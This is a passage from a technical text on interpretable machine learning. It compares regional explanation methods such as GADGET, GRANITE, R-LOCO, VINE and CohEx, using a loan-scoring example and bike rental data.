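Borgonovo and colleagues compared the methods on Hooker and Mentch's ten-variable simulation. At a correlation of 0.9, the true conditional importance of $x_1$ falls from 0.167 to 0.033. Their method came close to this value for linear regressions and neural networks but was more erratic for random forests. A second method based on knockoffs, synthetic variables built to mimic the dependence among the real ones, also came close. Free shuffling gave about 0.167 for the linear regressions and networks, and more for the forests. Borgonovo and colleagues attribute inflated scores to extrapolation,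 but only the forests' excess is an extrapolation error. A correct linear model extrapolates perfectly, and 0.167 is its correct marginal importance. Two importance measures that they built from ALE also missed the conditional values. One of them ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ level with the other variables that have a coefficient of 1, as a marginal measure should.

Their results on Boston house prices are more worrying. Of the three models they kept, a linear regression with interactions predicted best, explaining about 92% of the variance on test data. But freely shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised its squared error by about 220, while the variance of the prices is 84. For one case with a predicted price of 6, the property tax rate got a SHAP value of 448, and the calculation included a predicted price of −1,000. Large terms that cancel for real cases, as in $10x_1 - 9x_2$,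 would produce this pattern. The random forest was barely affected, probably because it averages training outcomes and so can't predict a price outside their range.

Conditional shuffling reduced the importance of the zoning variable from 220 to 0.72 with the first method and to 54 with the knockoff method. Both methods should estimate the same quantity if the Gaussian copula holds, so the 75-fold gap means that at least one of them fails badly on these data. Borgonovo and colleagues also plot the model's predictions before and after shuffling, which requires no conditional distribution. A long tail of absurd prices after free shuffling is a reason not to read the scores as statements about real houses.

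## Dividing the input space into regions where variables act alike

A global average can mislead even when the variables are independent and the model scores no impossible cases. In the loan example, the average slope of one half for income fits no applicant, while separate curves for the employed and the self-employed would both be correct. We can see where to divide the applicants because we know the rule, but for a trained model an analyst has to search for the division.

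Several researchers have tried such searches on hourly bike rentals from the Capital Bikeshare system in 2011 and 2012. In *Fast and Accurate Regional Effect Plots for Automated Tabular Data Analysis*, Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on these data and plotted the effect of the hour. On average, predicted rentals peaked at about 8:30 and 17:00. Working days had the same two commuter peaks, but on other days rentals rose from 9:00, peaked at noon and fell off by 16:00. MCML's *From Global to Regional Explanations* (2026), an article from the Munich research centre behind one of the search methods, instead describes the average as a midday bump that fits neither commuters nor weekend riders. About two thirds of days are working days, so the average should keep weaker commuter peaks, as Gkolemis and colleagues found. Either way, the average hides the difference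 between the two kinds of day. A rental company that looked only at Gkolemis and colleagues' average curve might offer a midday discount every day, even on non-working days, when rentals peak at noon.

### Restricting a measure to a region

To make a measure regional, *GRANITE* restricts every distribution in its calculation to the region $\Omega$. For the PD curve this gives

$$\mathrm{PD}_{j|\Omega}(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[F(z, X_{-j}) \mid X \in \Omega\big].$$

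Regional permutation importance shuffles a variable only among the region's cases and measures the error only on them. A regional Sobol index uses variances within the region. The way a measure counts interactions, such as the weights in the Shapley formula, stays the same. For baseline removal, the analyst must also decide whether to use a single baseline for all regions or choose one for each.

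In the loan example, the natural regions are the two employment types. Each cell of the table lists income, savings and employment type, in that order.

| Measure | All applicants | Employed | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Sobol index | 1/4, 1/4, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Shapley effect | 3/8, 3/8, 1/4 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Total Sobol index | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
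| Permutation importance | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 0, 0 | 0, 2/3, 0 |

The three variance measures disagree about the whole population and agree inside each region, where no interactions are left to count differently.

Employment type scores zero in both regions on every measure because it has only one value in each, so shuffling it changes nothing. Yet it determines whether the score is income or savings, which a reader can learn only from the definition of the regions. The same thing happened with working day in the bike data. In a boosted tree model, permutation importance ranked it second among ten variables overall but gave it no importance inside the regions. *GRANITE* points out that the variable still matters, because the model behaves differently on the two sides of the split.

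This zero is more dangerous when an auditor chooses the regions by hand. Suppose the lender adds 0.3 to the score of every employed applicant. If an auditor analyses the employed and the self-employed separately, employment type will still score zero in both groups, and the curves for income and savings will have the same shapes as before. The bonus appears only in the difference between the two groups' average scores.

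### How GADGET searches for regions

GADGET, short for generalized additive decomposition of global effects, is a search procedure by Herbinger and colleagues. Since ICE curves differ in shape only when variables interact, GADGET looks for regions where the curves have nearly the same shape, so that the PD curve describes every case well. With ICE and PD curves, the steps are:

1. Choose the variables of interest, whose curves should agree, and the variables on which the search may split. The two sets can be the same.
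2. For each variable of interest, draw every case's ICE curve and shift it so that its average height is zero.
3. At each value on a grid, take the squared distance between each shifted curve and the average of the shifted curves. The sum over all cases and grid values is the variable's spread.
4. For every split variable and every cutpoint, divide the region in two, shift the curves again within each part, and add up the spreads in both parts over all variables of interest. Keep the split with the smallest total.
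5. Repeat the search inside each part until a stopping rule applies.

In symbols, the spread of variable $j$ in region $\Omega$ is

$$R_j(\Omega) = \sum_{z}\;\sum_{i:\,x^{(i)}\in\Omega}\big[h_j^{(i)}(z) - \bar h_j(z)\big]^2,$$

where $h_j^{(i)}$ is the shifted curve of case $i$, $\bar h_j$ is the average shifted curve, and $z$ runs over the grid values inside the region.

The shift in step 2 is necessary because the height of an ICE curve depends partly on variables that don't interact with the one being varied. Take the model $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_1x_2$, with all variables uniform between −1 and 1. For a case with $x_2 = 0.5$ and $x_3 = 0.9$, the ICE curve for $x_1$ is $1.4 + 1.5x_1$, and the shift removes the 1.4. The average shifted curve is $x_1$, so this case's curve differs from it by $0.5x_1$, which is the interaction term $x_1x_2$ at $x_2 = 0.5$. Herbinger and colleagues prove that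 the spread of shifted curves always comes only from interactions involving the varied variable.

In the loan example, the shifted income curve has a slope of 1 for an employed applicant and 0 for a self-employed one. The average curve has a slope of 1/2, so at an income of $z$ every applicant's curve is $z/2$ away from it. The squared distance averages 1/12 over all incomes, and by symmetry it is also 1/12 for savings. For employment type, each applicant's curve has two points, one above zero and one below, each by half the difference between the applicant's income and savings. The average curve is zero at both points, so the squared distance averages 1/6. The three averages add up to 1/3, which is also the total gap between the pure and full answers for individual applicants.

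Splitting on employment type reduces all three spreads to zero, because each variable's shifted curves are then identical within each group. Splitting at an income of 0 instead would leave more than half of the total spread. The search therefore splits on employment type first and then stops.

Half of the 1/3 was employment type's own spread, which this split would have removed anyway because employment type is constant within either region. The percentage of spread removed can therefore make a split on a two-valued variable look better than it is if that variable is also one of the variables of interest.

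The search also works on a learned model. Herbinger and colleagues simulated 500 cases in which the outcome was $3x_1 + x_3$ when $x_3$ was positive and $-3x_1 + x_3$ otherwise, plus noise. They trained a small neural network on these cases and let GADGET split on any of the three variables. It split once, at $x_3 = -0.003$, which removed 99% of the spread.

If the search may split on every variable involved in an interaction, enough splits will remove all the spread. Within each region, the model then equals a constant plus one curve per variable. This can take a very large number of splits, so Herbinger and colleagues recommend limiting the tree to a depth of 3 to 6 and requiring each split to achieve at least 10% to 25% of the previous split's reduction. They base these values on experience with their examples, not on theory. An analyst can also set a minimum number of cases per region,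 or stop when the splits have removed a chosen share of the original spread.

### Testing for interactions before splitting

Curves can also vary because the model fits noise or mixes the effects of correlated variables. Searching over all variables then wastes splits on accidental patterns. PINT, a permutation-based interaction test by Herbinger and colleagues, estimates how much spread arises this way. It shuffles the outcomes among the cases, which breaks the relationship between inputs and outcome but keeps the correlations among the inputs. It then refits the model on the shuffled data and computes each variable's spread. After 100 or 200 repetitions, a variable counts as interacting if its spread in the original model exceeds about 95% of its spreads in the refitted models.

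PINT was tested on four independent variables with an outcome of $\beta x_1x_2$ plus noise, using 1,000 simulated data sets for each value of $\beta$. When $\beta$ was zero, PINT wrongly flagged each variable about 5% of the time, which was the intended rate. As $\beta$ grew, it flagged $x_1$ and $x_2$ almost always and the other two almost never.

PINT can fail when variables are strongly correlated. In one simulation, the outcome was $\beta x_1 e^{x_2}$ plus noise, and $x_3$ was a nearly exact copy of $e^{x_2}$. The model could fit the data with the simpler product $x_1x_3$, and PINT flagged $x_3$ as interacting far too often. Herbinger and colleagues count this as a false positive because $x_3$ has no influence on the simulated outcome. But if the model learned that product, $x_3$ does interact with $x_1$ in the model, and the flag is wrong only about the process that produced the data.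 Herbinger and colleagues describe PINT as a detection procedure, not a formal test, because shuffled outcomes represent only one of many ways a variable could have no interactions.

Screening helped modestly in their main comparison. The outcome was $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2x_1x_2$, where $x_3$ was close to $x_2$, and a fourth variable had no effect on the outcome. Without PINT, GADGET sometimes split on the third and fourth variables. With PINT, it split only on the first two, but it removed about the same share of the spread, and the median number of regions fell by at most one.

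On the bike data, PINT flagged only the hour and working day in a random forest. One split on working day then removed 88% of the spread of these two variables, though part of that spread was working day's own. PINT flagged no other variables, which is surprising because *GRANITE* shows large differences between individual curves for temperature and year in its boosted model of the same system. The forest had no input for the year, but it did have the number of casual riders, which is presumably part of the rental count it was predicting. With that number fixed, temperature may have little further effect on the prediction.

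Herbinger and colleagues then allowed splits on temperature as well. GADGET divided the working days by temperature, which reduced the spread of the hour's effects by another 15% but barely reduced the spread of temperature's effects. They conclude that interactions can be asymmetric. A simpler explanation is that they measured the spread of slopes, as ALE does. Within a narrow range of temperatures, the slope for the hour can no longer vary much with temperature, but the slope for temperature still varies with the hour.

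### When correlation misleads the search

GADGET can replace ICE curves with SHAP values or with the small prediction changes behind ALE, which stay close to the data. Herbinger and colleagues compared the three versions on the formula in which $x_3$ reverses the slope of $x_1$. They varied the correlation between the two variables, drew 1,000 cases for each of 30 runs, and checked whether the first split was on $x_3$.

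Up to a correlation of 0.7, all three versions chose $x_3$ in every run. At 0.9, with a neural network, ALE still chose it in 100% of runs, SHAP in 97% and PD in 70%. The gap between ALE and SHAP is a single run, but the SHAP version also made an unnecessary second split in seven runs. With an additive model that contained the correct interaction term, the PD version went wrong only once, so most of its failures with the network must be due to the network's behaviour outside the data. The network's accuracy would not have revealed the problem, since its mean squared error was 0.104 and the noise alone accounted for 0.09. These results are good evidence of a weakness in the PD version, although they come from one formula with three variables.

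Gkolemis and colleagues consider the extreme case in which $x_3$ always equals $x_1$. Their method, regional RHALE, measures the spread of the model's slopes at the recorded cases. All cases with the same $x_1$ have the same slope, so the method makes no split. The PD version splits at $x_3 = 0$, which they call incorrect, but this split accurately describes the formula, in which the sign of the slope depends on $x_3$. It is unhelpful only to someone interested in cases that can occur, because in those cases $x_1$ already determines the sign. The right boundaries for regions therefore also depend on whether the aim is to explain the model or the data.

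SHAP values create a different problem for the search because they divide each interaction among its variables. In the loan example, the SHAP value of income for employed applicants has a slope of 3/4 when we compute it over all applicants, and 1 only when we recompute it within the region of employed applicants. In larger models, the search can miss interactions altogether if we don't recompute the SHAP values. Herbinger and colleagues simulated an outcome in which the slope of one variable depended on a chain of others. When they recomputed the SHAP values after each split, or used PD or ALE instead, GADGET made the correct second round of splits in about 90% of runs on a boosted tree model. When they computed the SHAP values only once, it did so in 10%.

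Recomputing adds time to a calculation that is already slow. For a 20-layer neural network, finding regions took Gkolemis and colleagues about four minutes per variable with PD, about one minute with ALE, and less than 15 seconds with regional RHALE. They left SHAP out of the comparison because it took over 30 minutes even for fairly light models. RHALE is fast because it computes each case's slope only once, but it needs a model that has slopes, so it can't be used on a random forest.

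### What other methods minimise

GADGET and related methods differ mainly in the quantity they are designed to reduce. The descriptions here of REPID, FD-Trees and transformation trees follow *GRANITE*.

| Method | Quantity it minimises within regions | Variables considered together |
|---|---|---|
| REPID | Spread of ICE curves around the PD curve | One |
| GADGET | Spread of ICE curves, ALE slopes or SHAP values around their average | Any chosen set |
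| Regional RHALE | Spread of slopes at recorded cases | One |
| FD-Trees | Squared gap between two of the pure, Shapley and full effects | All |
| Transformation trees | Dependence of a variable on the others | One |
| GRANITE | Gap between two chosen explanations | All, or groups |

REPID is the same as the PD version of GADGET with one variable of interest. Its drawback is that each variable gets its own regions, so someone who wants to understand ten variables may have to remember ten ways of dividing the cases. Gkolemis and colleagues ran their experiments in Effector, a Python package that searches for splits to reduce the spread of one variable's effect.

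FD-Trees, by Laberge and colleagues, split the input space directly to reduce the disagreement between measures. The analyst can choose which of three gaps between measures to reduce, but the choice matters only if the model has interactions among three or more variables. When all interactions are between pairs, the Shapley value lies halfway between the pure and full effects, so the three gaps are proportional and lead to the same splits.

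Transformation trees, by Molnar and colleagues, address correlation instead of interaction. The method searches for regions where a variable has nearly the same distribution whatever the values of the others. Shuffling the variable within such a region creates few unrealistic cases, and ordinary and conditional permutation importance are nearly equal there. The method can't fully succeed for the lender who records every income twice, because the two figures match exactly in any region that contains more than one income. Narrow regions still help, because shuffling within them replaces an income with a similar one.

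### Looking for regions where explanations agree

GRANITE covers all of these goals with one definition. The analyst chooses two explanations, $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, that differ either in how they count interactions or in how they remove variables. Their disagreement in a region is

$$\mathcal{R}_\Omega(\phi_1,\phi_2) = \mathbb{E}_\Omega\Big[\sum_j \ell\big(\phi_{1|\Omega}(j) - \phi_{2|\Omega}(j)\big)\Big],$$

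where $\ell$ is usually the square or the absolute value, and $\mathbb{E}_\Omega$ averages over the region's cases if the explanations are local. *GRANITE* proves that if two explanations differ only in how they count interactions, the gap between them is a weighted sum of interaction terms. If they differ only in using marginal or conditional removal, the gap comes entirely from dependence among the variables. The choice of explanations thus determines whether the search reduces interactions or dependence.

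Applicant A's pure effect differs from the full effect for all three variables when we compute them over all applicants. The two effects are equal when we compute them over only the employed applicants, and they match the SHAP values of 0.8, 0 and 0.

The search first combines each case's value of one variable with every other case's remaining values and stores the model's predictions in a table. With 1,000 cases and ten variables, that takes ten million predictions. It can then evaluate any split by averaging over the relevant part of the table, without running the model again. It tries up to 40 cutpoints per variable, keeps at least 20 cases in each region, and continues splitting to a fixed depth. Finally, starting from the ends of the tree, it undoes splits that reduce the disagreement too little to justify the extra region.

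*GRANITE* tested this on the bike data with a boosted tree model, a neural network and a random forest. The boosted model's typical error was 43 rentals, compared with a standard deviation of 181 for hourly rentals. Each test used training data to find the regions and test data to measure the disagreement. The results are averages over five runs. The table shows the disagreement that remained for the boosted model, as a percentage of the disagreement without regions.

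| Explanations compared | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE and PD | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Permutation importance and pure importance | 42% | 16% | 6% |
| Conditional average and PD | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| Conditional and ordinary permutation importance | 26% | 6% | 3% |

The conditional average in the third row is the curve that averages predictions over cases with similar values of the variable. The other two models had similar results, with 3% of the gap between ICE and PD left at depth 3 for the neural network and 4% for the forest. Since the regions came from separate data, the improvement doesn't come only from fitting many small groups.

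These percentages need care because they compare the remaining disagreement with the original disagreement, not with the size of the effects inside a region. One region GRANITE found when comparing ICE and PD curves is early mornings on working days, where predicted rentals hardly respond to any variable, so the curves are all flat and agree easily. Agreement about the working-day variable is also partly automatic. Ordinary permutation importance ranked it second overall, while conditional importance gave it zero because the day of the week and the holiday indicator together determine it. Both scores were zero within the regions, where the splits had left the variable little or no effect. The percentages also don't show whether agreement between explanations makes them more likely to be correct.

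### The price of more regions

Both GADGET and GRANITE work best when effects change abruptly, as they do between the employed and the self-employed, and smooth interactions are harder for them. Suppose a model is $x_1x_2$, with both variables uniform, so that the slope of $x_1$ equals $x_2$. If we cut the range of $x_2$ into $K$ equal strips, $1/K^2$ of the spread in the curves for $x_1$ remains. Four regions leave about 6% and ten leave 1%, which is acceptable for a single interaction. But a model that sums three such products, each from a separate pair of variables, needs four strips per pair to reach the same 6%, which makes $4^3 = 64$ regions.

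A tree that chooses one split at a time can also miss structure that appears only after two splits. Suppose a lender's score equals income for employed renters and self-employed homeowners, and savings for everybody else, with all four groups equally large. Splitting by both employment type and home ownership gives four regions that describe the role of income perfectly. But if we split by only one of them, income still determines the score for half of the applicants on each side. If income is the only variable of interest, no first split reduces the spread, so a search that requires an immediate improvement stops without splitting at all.

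Treating every variable as a variable of interest solves the problem in this example. A split by employment type then removes that variable's own spread, so the search can select it, and the next split, by home ownership, removes the remaining spread. GRANITE grows the tree first and undoes splits afterwards, which may also help, because a split that achieves nothing by itself is kept if later splits make it useful. Neither method guarantees the best set of regions.

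Accepting more complicated explanations inside regions can also limit how many are needed. *GRANITE* can allow interactions between pairs of variables and search only for regions without interactions among three or more. On the bike data, it then splits on working day, and a two-variable plot shows the remaining interaction between hour and temperature. Temperature has its largest effect at commuting times on working days and in the afternoon on other days.

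This works less well with many variables. For a simulated robot arm with eight joint angles, explaining each angle separately took eight regions with eight curves each, 64 in total. Allowing pairs of angles reduced the regions to four, but eight angles form 28 pairs, so a complete account would require 112 two-variable plots. In two of the four regions, the interaction between the fifth and eighth angles still depended strongly on other angles.

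Screening out variables helps more in such cases. Herbinger and colleagues applied GADGET to a forest that classified e-mails as spam using 57 variables. They first dropped the variables whose ICE curves all had nearly the same shape, which left 30, and PINT then reduced these to 12. GADGET divided the e-mails into five regions, starting with the frequency of dollar signs, and removed 67% of the spread. A reader has to examine 12 plots with five curves each, and these still omit a third of the variation between e-mails.

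How much variation between individual cases a regional curve can leave out depends on its use. A planner choosing when to move bikes between stations may need only the two curves for working days and other days, while an applicant who wants to know what would raise their own score needs a region where the individual curves hardly differ. GADGET shows how much individual cases still vary at each value by drawing a band around each regional PD curve or plotting the standard deviation of the slopes above an ALE curve. In the random forest for bike rentals, the hour's effect still varied noticeably on working days after the split, so the curve for those days only approximates the effect on any particular working day.

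## Grouping predictions by the variables they depend on

GADGET and GRANITE start from conditions, such as "working day", and check how well explanations agree among the cases that meet them. Other methods first measure what each prediction depends on, then group the predictions that depend on the same variables, and only then look for a way to describe each group. These groups can have any shape, so the methods may find some that a search over splits would miss. But a loan officer, for example, may not be able to tell which group an applicant belongs to.

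### Clustering cases by their losses

Amoukou and Brunel propose R-LOCO, or regional LOCO, as an alternative to SHAP and LIME. Ordinary LOCO averages the rise in loss over all cases, whereas R-LOCO keeps the rise for each case $i$ and each variable $j$,

$$\Delta_j^{(i)} = \ell\big(F_{-j}(x^{(i)}_{-j}),\, y^{(i)}\big) - \ell\big(F(x^{(i)}),\, y^{(i)}\big),$$

and uses it as follows:

1. Fit one model with all the variables and, for each variable, another model without it.
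2. Compute $\Delta_j^{(i)}$ for every variable, so that each case has a list of losses.
3. Cluster the cases that have similar lists. The default algorithm, affinity propagation, chooses the number of clusters itself.
4. Average the lists within each cluster. These averages are the explanation for every case in it.
5. Assign each new case to the cluster whose members have the most similar inputs, and give it that cluster's averages.

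Applicant A's score is 0.8. Without income, the best prediction for A is 0, so the squared loss is 0.64. Without savings, the best prediction is still 0.8 and the loss is 0. Without employment type, the best prediction is 0.7 and the loss is 0.01. These losses are the squares of A's full effects, 0.8, 0 and 0.1, as they always are for a perfect model with independent variables and squared error.

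Two applicants can have similar lists even if the model scores them in different ways. An employed applicant with an income of 0 and savings of 0.8 has losses of 0, 0 and 0.16. A self-employed applicant with an income of 0.8 and savings of 0 has the same losses. In both cases, leaving out the variable that determines the score causes no loss, because its value happens to be average. Clustering therefore puts the two applicants together, although the model scores the first on income and the second on savings.

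The rule for assigning new cases favours small clusters because, as printed, it adds up the distances from the new case to all members of each cluster and picks the cluster with the smallest total. Suppose 60% of applicants were employed, the clusters matched the two employment types perfectly, and the lender coded employment type as 0 or 1. The rule would then assign A, who is employed, to the self-employed cluster. Averaging the distances instead of adding them would correct this.

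R-LOCO needs only recorded inputs and outputs, so an analyst can use it on a model they can't query. But the scores then come from models the analyst has refitted, so they describe the original model only as well as the refitted models approximate it.

### Two meanings of importance within a group

A variable's importance among the employed can mean two things. R-LOCO fits the models to all applicants and then averages the losses over the employed. The regional measures in the previous section use only the employed at every step, including refitting.

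| Scores under squared error | Income | Savings | Employment type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A's own losses | 0.64 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Losses from models for everyone, averaged over the employed | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| LOCO restricted to the employed | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The averaged scores measure how much worse predictions for the employed would become if the lender stopped recording a variable for everybody, whereas the restricted scores measure how much worse a model built only for the employed would become without that variable.

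An auditor who wants to know whether employment type influences the scores of the employed should use the averaged version, because the restricted score is zero however the lender uses that variable. The averaged scores are also consistent with the global ones, since averaging them over the two employment types gives the LOCO score of 1/6 for each variable.

However, averaged scores for one group can depend on how the model treats another. If the lender doubled the score of every self-employed applicant, the scores of employed applicants would not change, but the averaged importance of employment type among them would rise from 1/6 to 5/12. This conflicts with Amoukou and Brunel's theorem that the averaged scores for a cluster inside one region of a piecewise linear model depend only on that region's formula. Their proof covers only variables that are not used to define the regions, and the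 result holds for those variables. When a cluster mixes regions, the distortion is proportional to the share of cases from outside the region.

A variable's average importance in a group can also differ greatly from its importance for one member. Among the employed, employment type is half as important as income, but for A, whose income and savings are close together, the loss for employment type is only 1/64 of the loss for income.

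### Tests with known answers

Amoukou and Brunel tested R-LOCO on three invented models with independent variables and averaged the results over 50 runs. The first is the model described earlier, which adds one pair of variables or another depending on the sign of $x_6$. The second switches between two sums, each with a linear, a squared and a square-root term. The third adds two products of variables and has two switches, which create four regions. A variable counts as active for a case if it appears in the formula for that case's region. The table shows the share of active variables that each method ranked at the top. The last row shows the result expected from choosing at random among the variables in each model.

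| Method | Simple sums | Curved terms | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| R-LOCO, clustering on inputs instead of losses | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Global LOCO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SHAP | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Random choice | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

R-LOCO clearly did best, but its lead is less informative than it looks because something in the set-up probably lowered SHAP's scores. SHAP did about as well as random choice, or worse, on all three models, yet exact SHAP values should recover about 80% of the active variables in the first model, as calculated earlier.

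The ground truth used in these tests also favors R-LOCO. If a variable doesn't appear in the formula for a case's region, leaving it out doesn't change the best prediction for that case, so its loss is zero. With perfect refits, each case's losses would identify every active variable in all three models without any clustering. In these tests, clustering can help only by averaging out errors in the refitted models, and it does harm when it groups cases from different regions. A comparison with the unclustered losses would have shown which effect was larger, but Amoukou and Brunel don't report one. Even perfectly computed SHAP values can fail this test, because they don't measure whether a variable appears in the region's formula.

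Amoukou and Brunel also left the switches out of the scoring because they might count as globally important. In the loan example, this would mean ignoring employment type. In the first model, the average loss for the switch is 1/3, the same as for each active variable, so R-LOCO would have scored lower if the switch had stayed in the ranking and counted as inactive. The exclusion also limits their finding that refitting the models inside each cluster works about as well as using the global ones, because the two approaches differ most in how they treat the switch.

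For the tests on real data, Amoukou and Brunel used boosted trees on two public data sets, Diabetes and California housing. They set the variables that each method ranked highest to zero and measured the change in error, then did the same for those it ranked lowest. On Diabetes, R-LOCO performed best, FD-Trees came second, and clustering the SHAP values was no better than using them directly. On California housing, R-LOCO was best at identifying the three most important variables and the unimportant ones, while FD-Trees was slightly better for the rest of the top-ranked variables.

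These results are encouraging because the variables in real data are correlated. But the test again suits R-LOCO because it measures changes in error, which R-LOCO uses to rank variables, whereas SHAP ranks them by their contribution to the prediction. Setting values to zero can also produce impossible cases, such as a Californian house at latitude zero, on the equator, if the data were not centred first.

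R-LOCO doesn't describe the clusters it finds. To describe those for the first model, Amoukou and Brunel trained a small decision tree to predict which cluster a case belongs to. The tree splits first on whether $x_6$ is negative, which they take as evidence that R-LOCO found the true regions. But as printed, the tree then gives the same label to every case with a negative $x_6$ and to the 78% of other cases that have $x_4$ above −0.56. Using the tree to explain the clusters would therefore put most cases from both regions into one cluster.

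### When the same variable pushes in opposite directions

Amoukou and Brunel give the model $x_2 \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(x_1)$ as an example where R-LOCO fails. In lending terms, the score equals savings for employed applicants and minus savings for self-employed ones. If either savings or employment type is missing, the best prediction is 0, so both losses equal the square of the applicant's savings. The lists look the same in both groups, so clustering can't separate them.

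They suggest adding the signed difference between the full and refitted predictions to each list, and state that this makes the groups easy to tell apart, but the longer list separates high scores from low ones rather than the employed from the self-employed. For example, an employed applicant with savings of 0.5 and a self-employed applicant with savings of −0.5 both have a score of 0.5, so they have the same losses and the same signed differences.

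Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the groups are for. Predictions in both groups depend on the same two variables to the same degree, so a lender deciding which data to collect can treat the groups alike. But an applicant deciding whether to save more needs to know that extra savings help one group and hurt the other.

*VINE* (Britton, 2019) introduces a visual tool of the same name that can separate these groups by clustering effect curves. For each variable, the tool draws every case's ICE curve, clusters the curves with similar slopes, and plots an average curve for each cluster. It then searches for a condition that describes each cluster's members. In a model of bike rentals, it might show that rentals generally rise with temperature but that temperature matters less on weekdays. Britton treats such groups as exceptions to a global pattern, which remains on the plot for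 comparison.

To evaluate VINE, Britton predicted the model's outputs using only the information in VINE's plots. On several data sets, these predictions were better than those made from PD curves. This is a reasonable test of how much of the model's behaviour a plot conveys, but it doesn't show that VINE finds better groups than other regional methods, because several curves with conditions contain more information than one average curve.

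VINE's descriptions are short because each one comes from a tree with a single split. *REPID* (2022) criticises fitting these trees as an inconvenient second step. In its example, two clusters matched the variable with the strongest interaction, but five clusters did not form meaningful groups. Because VINE fits each condition separately, a case could meet the conditions of two clusters, or of none.

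The earlier lender uses income only for employed renters and self-employed homeowners. VINE could easily separate these applicants from the rest because only their income curves rise, but no single condition on employment type or home ownership describes them. GADGET could describe the groups with two splits, but it might never make the first.

*GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) finds regions by splitting on one variable at a time, so the splits themselves describe each region. It spreads sample points evenly over the range of every variable, runs the model on them, and fits one linear model to the results. It then orders the points by each variable in turn and splits at the value where the linear model's errors change most systematically. It fits a new linear model on each side and repeats until each one explains at least 95% of the variance or too few points remain. For $x_2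 \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(x_1)$, this procedure would split at $x_1 = 0$ and give $x_2$ a coefficient of 1 on one side and −1 on the other.

Each group can be described by the ranges of its variables, such as incomes above 0.5 with savings below 0. The group's coefficients explain each case in it, and averaging their absolute values over all groups, weighted by volume, gives a global score. Because the weights are based on volume rather than the number of cases, a large region that contains no applicants can influence the global score. When variables are correlated, many sample points are also combinations of values that never occur.

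GLEAMS recovered two simple piecewise linear models perfectly, but did less well on real data. One test used models trained on only some of the variables and checked whether an explanation ranked those variables at the top. On a Parkinson's disease data set, GLEAMS found a share of 0.50 with boosted trees and 0.60 with a neural network, against 0.97 and 0.80 for SHAP and 0.86 and 0.77 for LIME. Visani and colleagues describe GLEAMS as slightly worse than LIME but comparable, which understates the gap in these figures. They also tested how well scores match the loss from not knowing a variable. GLEAMS beat both SHAP and LIME on wine data, but did poorly for neural networks on the two data sets with more variables. They think more sample points would help. GLEAMS also requires every variable to be continuous, so it can't yet handle employment type.

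### Recomputing the explanations inside each group

Meng and colleagues believe that two models that behave identically inside a group should get the same explanation there, even if they behave differently elsewhere. Averaging SHAP or LIME scores over a group doesn't ensure this, because those scores also use predictions for cases outside the group. For example, Applicant A's SHAP value of 0.15 for savings comes entirely from how the model treats the self-employed.

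CohEx, their method, therefore recomputes the scores whenever the groups change:

1. Choose some cases at random as centres and assign every case to the nearest one.
2. Compute a local explanation for each case, such as its SHAP values, using only data from its own group.
3. Average the explanations within each group.
4. Add or remove centres to make the explanations within groups more similar, and reassign the cases.
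5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the groups stop improving, then start again from new random centres and keep the best result.

CohEx therefore measures the restricted kind of regional importance, and shares its blind spot for the variable that separates the groups.

Meng and colleagues compared four methods on the bike rental data, using SHAP values and about four groups. To test whether predictions outside a group influenced its explanation, they replaced some of the model's predictions there with random values and measured how much the explanation changed. They also repeated each method and measured how well the groups agreed, on a scale where 100% means identical groups and 0% means agreement no better than chance.

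| Method | Variation within groups | Change caused by altering the model outside | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | 0.66 | 3.60 | 80% |
| REPID | 1.16 | 2.53 | 100% |
| Clustering once, without recomputing | 0.48 | 3.19 | 39% |
| CohEx | 0.32 | 0.50 | 44% |

CohEx did best on the first two measures, as expected, since it is designed to reduce both. Meng and colleagues adapted VINE and REPID for this comparison to group SHAP values instead of ICE curves, so the results are only weak evidence about the original methods. The low agreement between runs is more worrying, because a bank can't safely base a policy on groups that change this much when an analyst reruns the method on the same data. Meng and colleagues attribute the instability to the random search and leave it as an open problem.

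In their invented patient data, ordinary LIME scored age above family history for almost every patient, so the methods that computed the scores only once found no group where family history mattered more. By recomputing the scores, CohEx did find such a group, and the model's decision within it does depend mainly on family history.

CohEx's groups never overlap, and straight boundaries separate them, but each boundary can involve many variables. To describe the groups in the bike data, Meng and colleagues list the variables whose values are most uniform or most unusual in each group. This profile describes a typical member but doesn't determine whether a particular case belongs to the group. For future work, they suggest defining the groups with simple rules.

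### Linking the scopes without a fixed set of groups

The GOALS method by Winn-Nuñez and colleagues connects local and global scores without forming groups. It adds the same constant to one variable in every case and records how each prediction changes. The individual changes are the local scores, and their average is the global score. In the loan example, adding 0.1 to everyone's income changes the prediction by 0.1 for the employed and 0 for the self-employed, for an average of 0.05. An analyst can see the two groups in the local scores but has to work out what distinguishes them.

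The global score can also miss a variable's effect completely. If savings raise the prediction for the employed and lower it by the same amount for the self-employed, the changes cancel and the average is zero. Variables without a natural unit cause another problem, since adding 1 to the code for employment type would give the employed a code that matches no category.

The main attraction of GOALS is speed. For Gaussian process regression, which predicts by comparing cases for similarity, Winn-Nuñez and colleagues derive a formula for the scores that requires updating only one matrix per variable. They report that it scales much better than SHAP as the numbers of cases and genetic markers grow. They also explain that GOALS may rank strongly correlated variables higher than SHAP does, because GOALS changes a variable while all the others are present, whereas SHAP averages over every subset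 of the others.

*Feature Importance via Sets of Locally Performant Linear Models* (Tohidian, Hill and colleagues, 2026) gives each case its own neighbourhood instead of assigning it to a shared group. The method looks for a region around the case where the model or the data behave consistently. Within that region, it considers all the models that predict nearly as well as the best one, to avoid relying on a single model.

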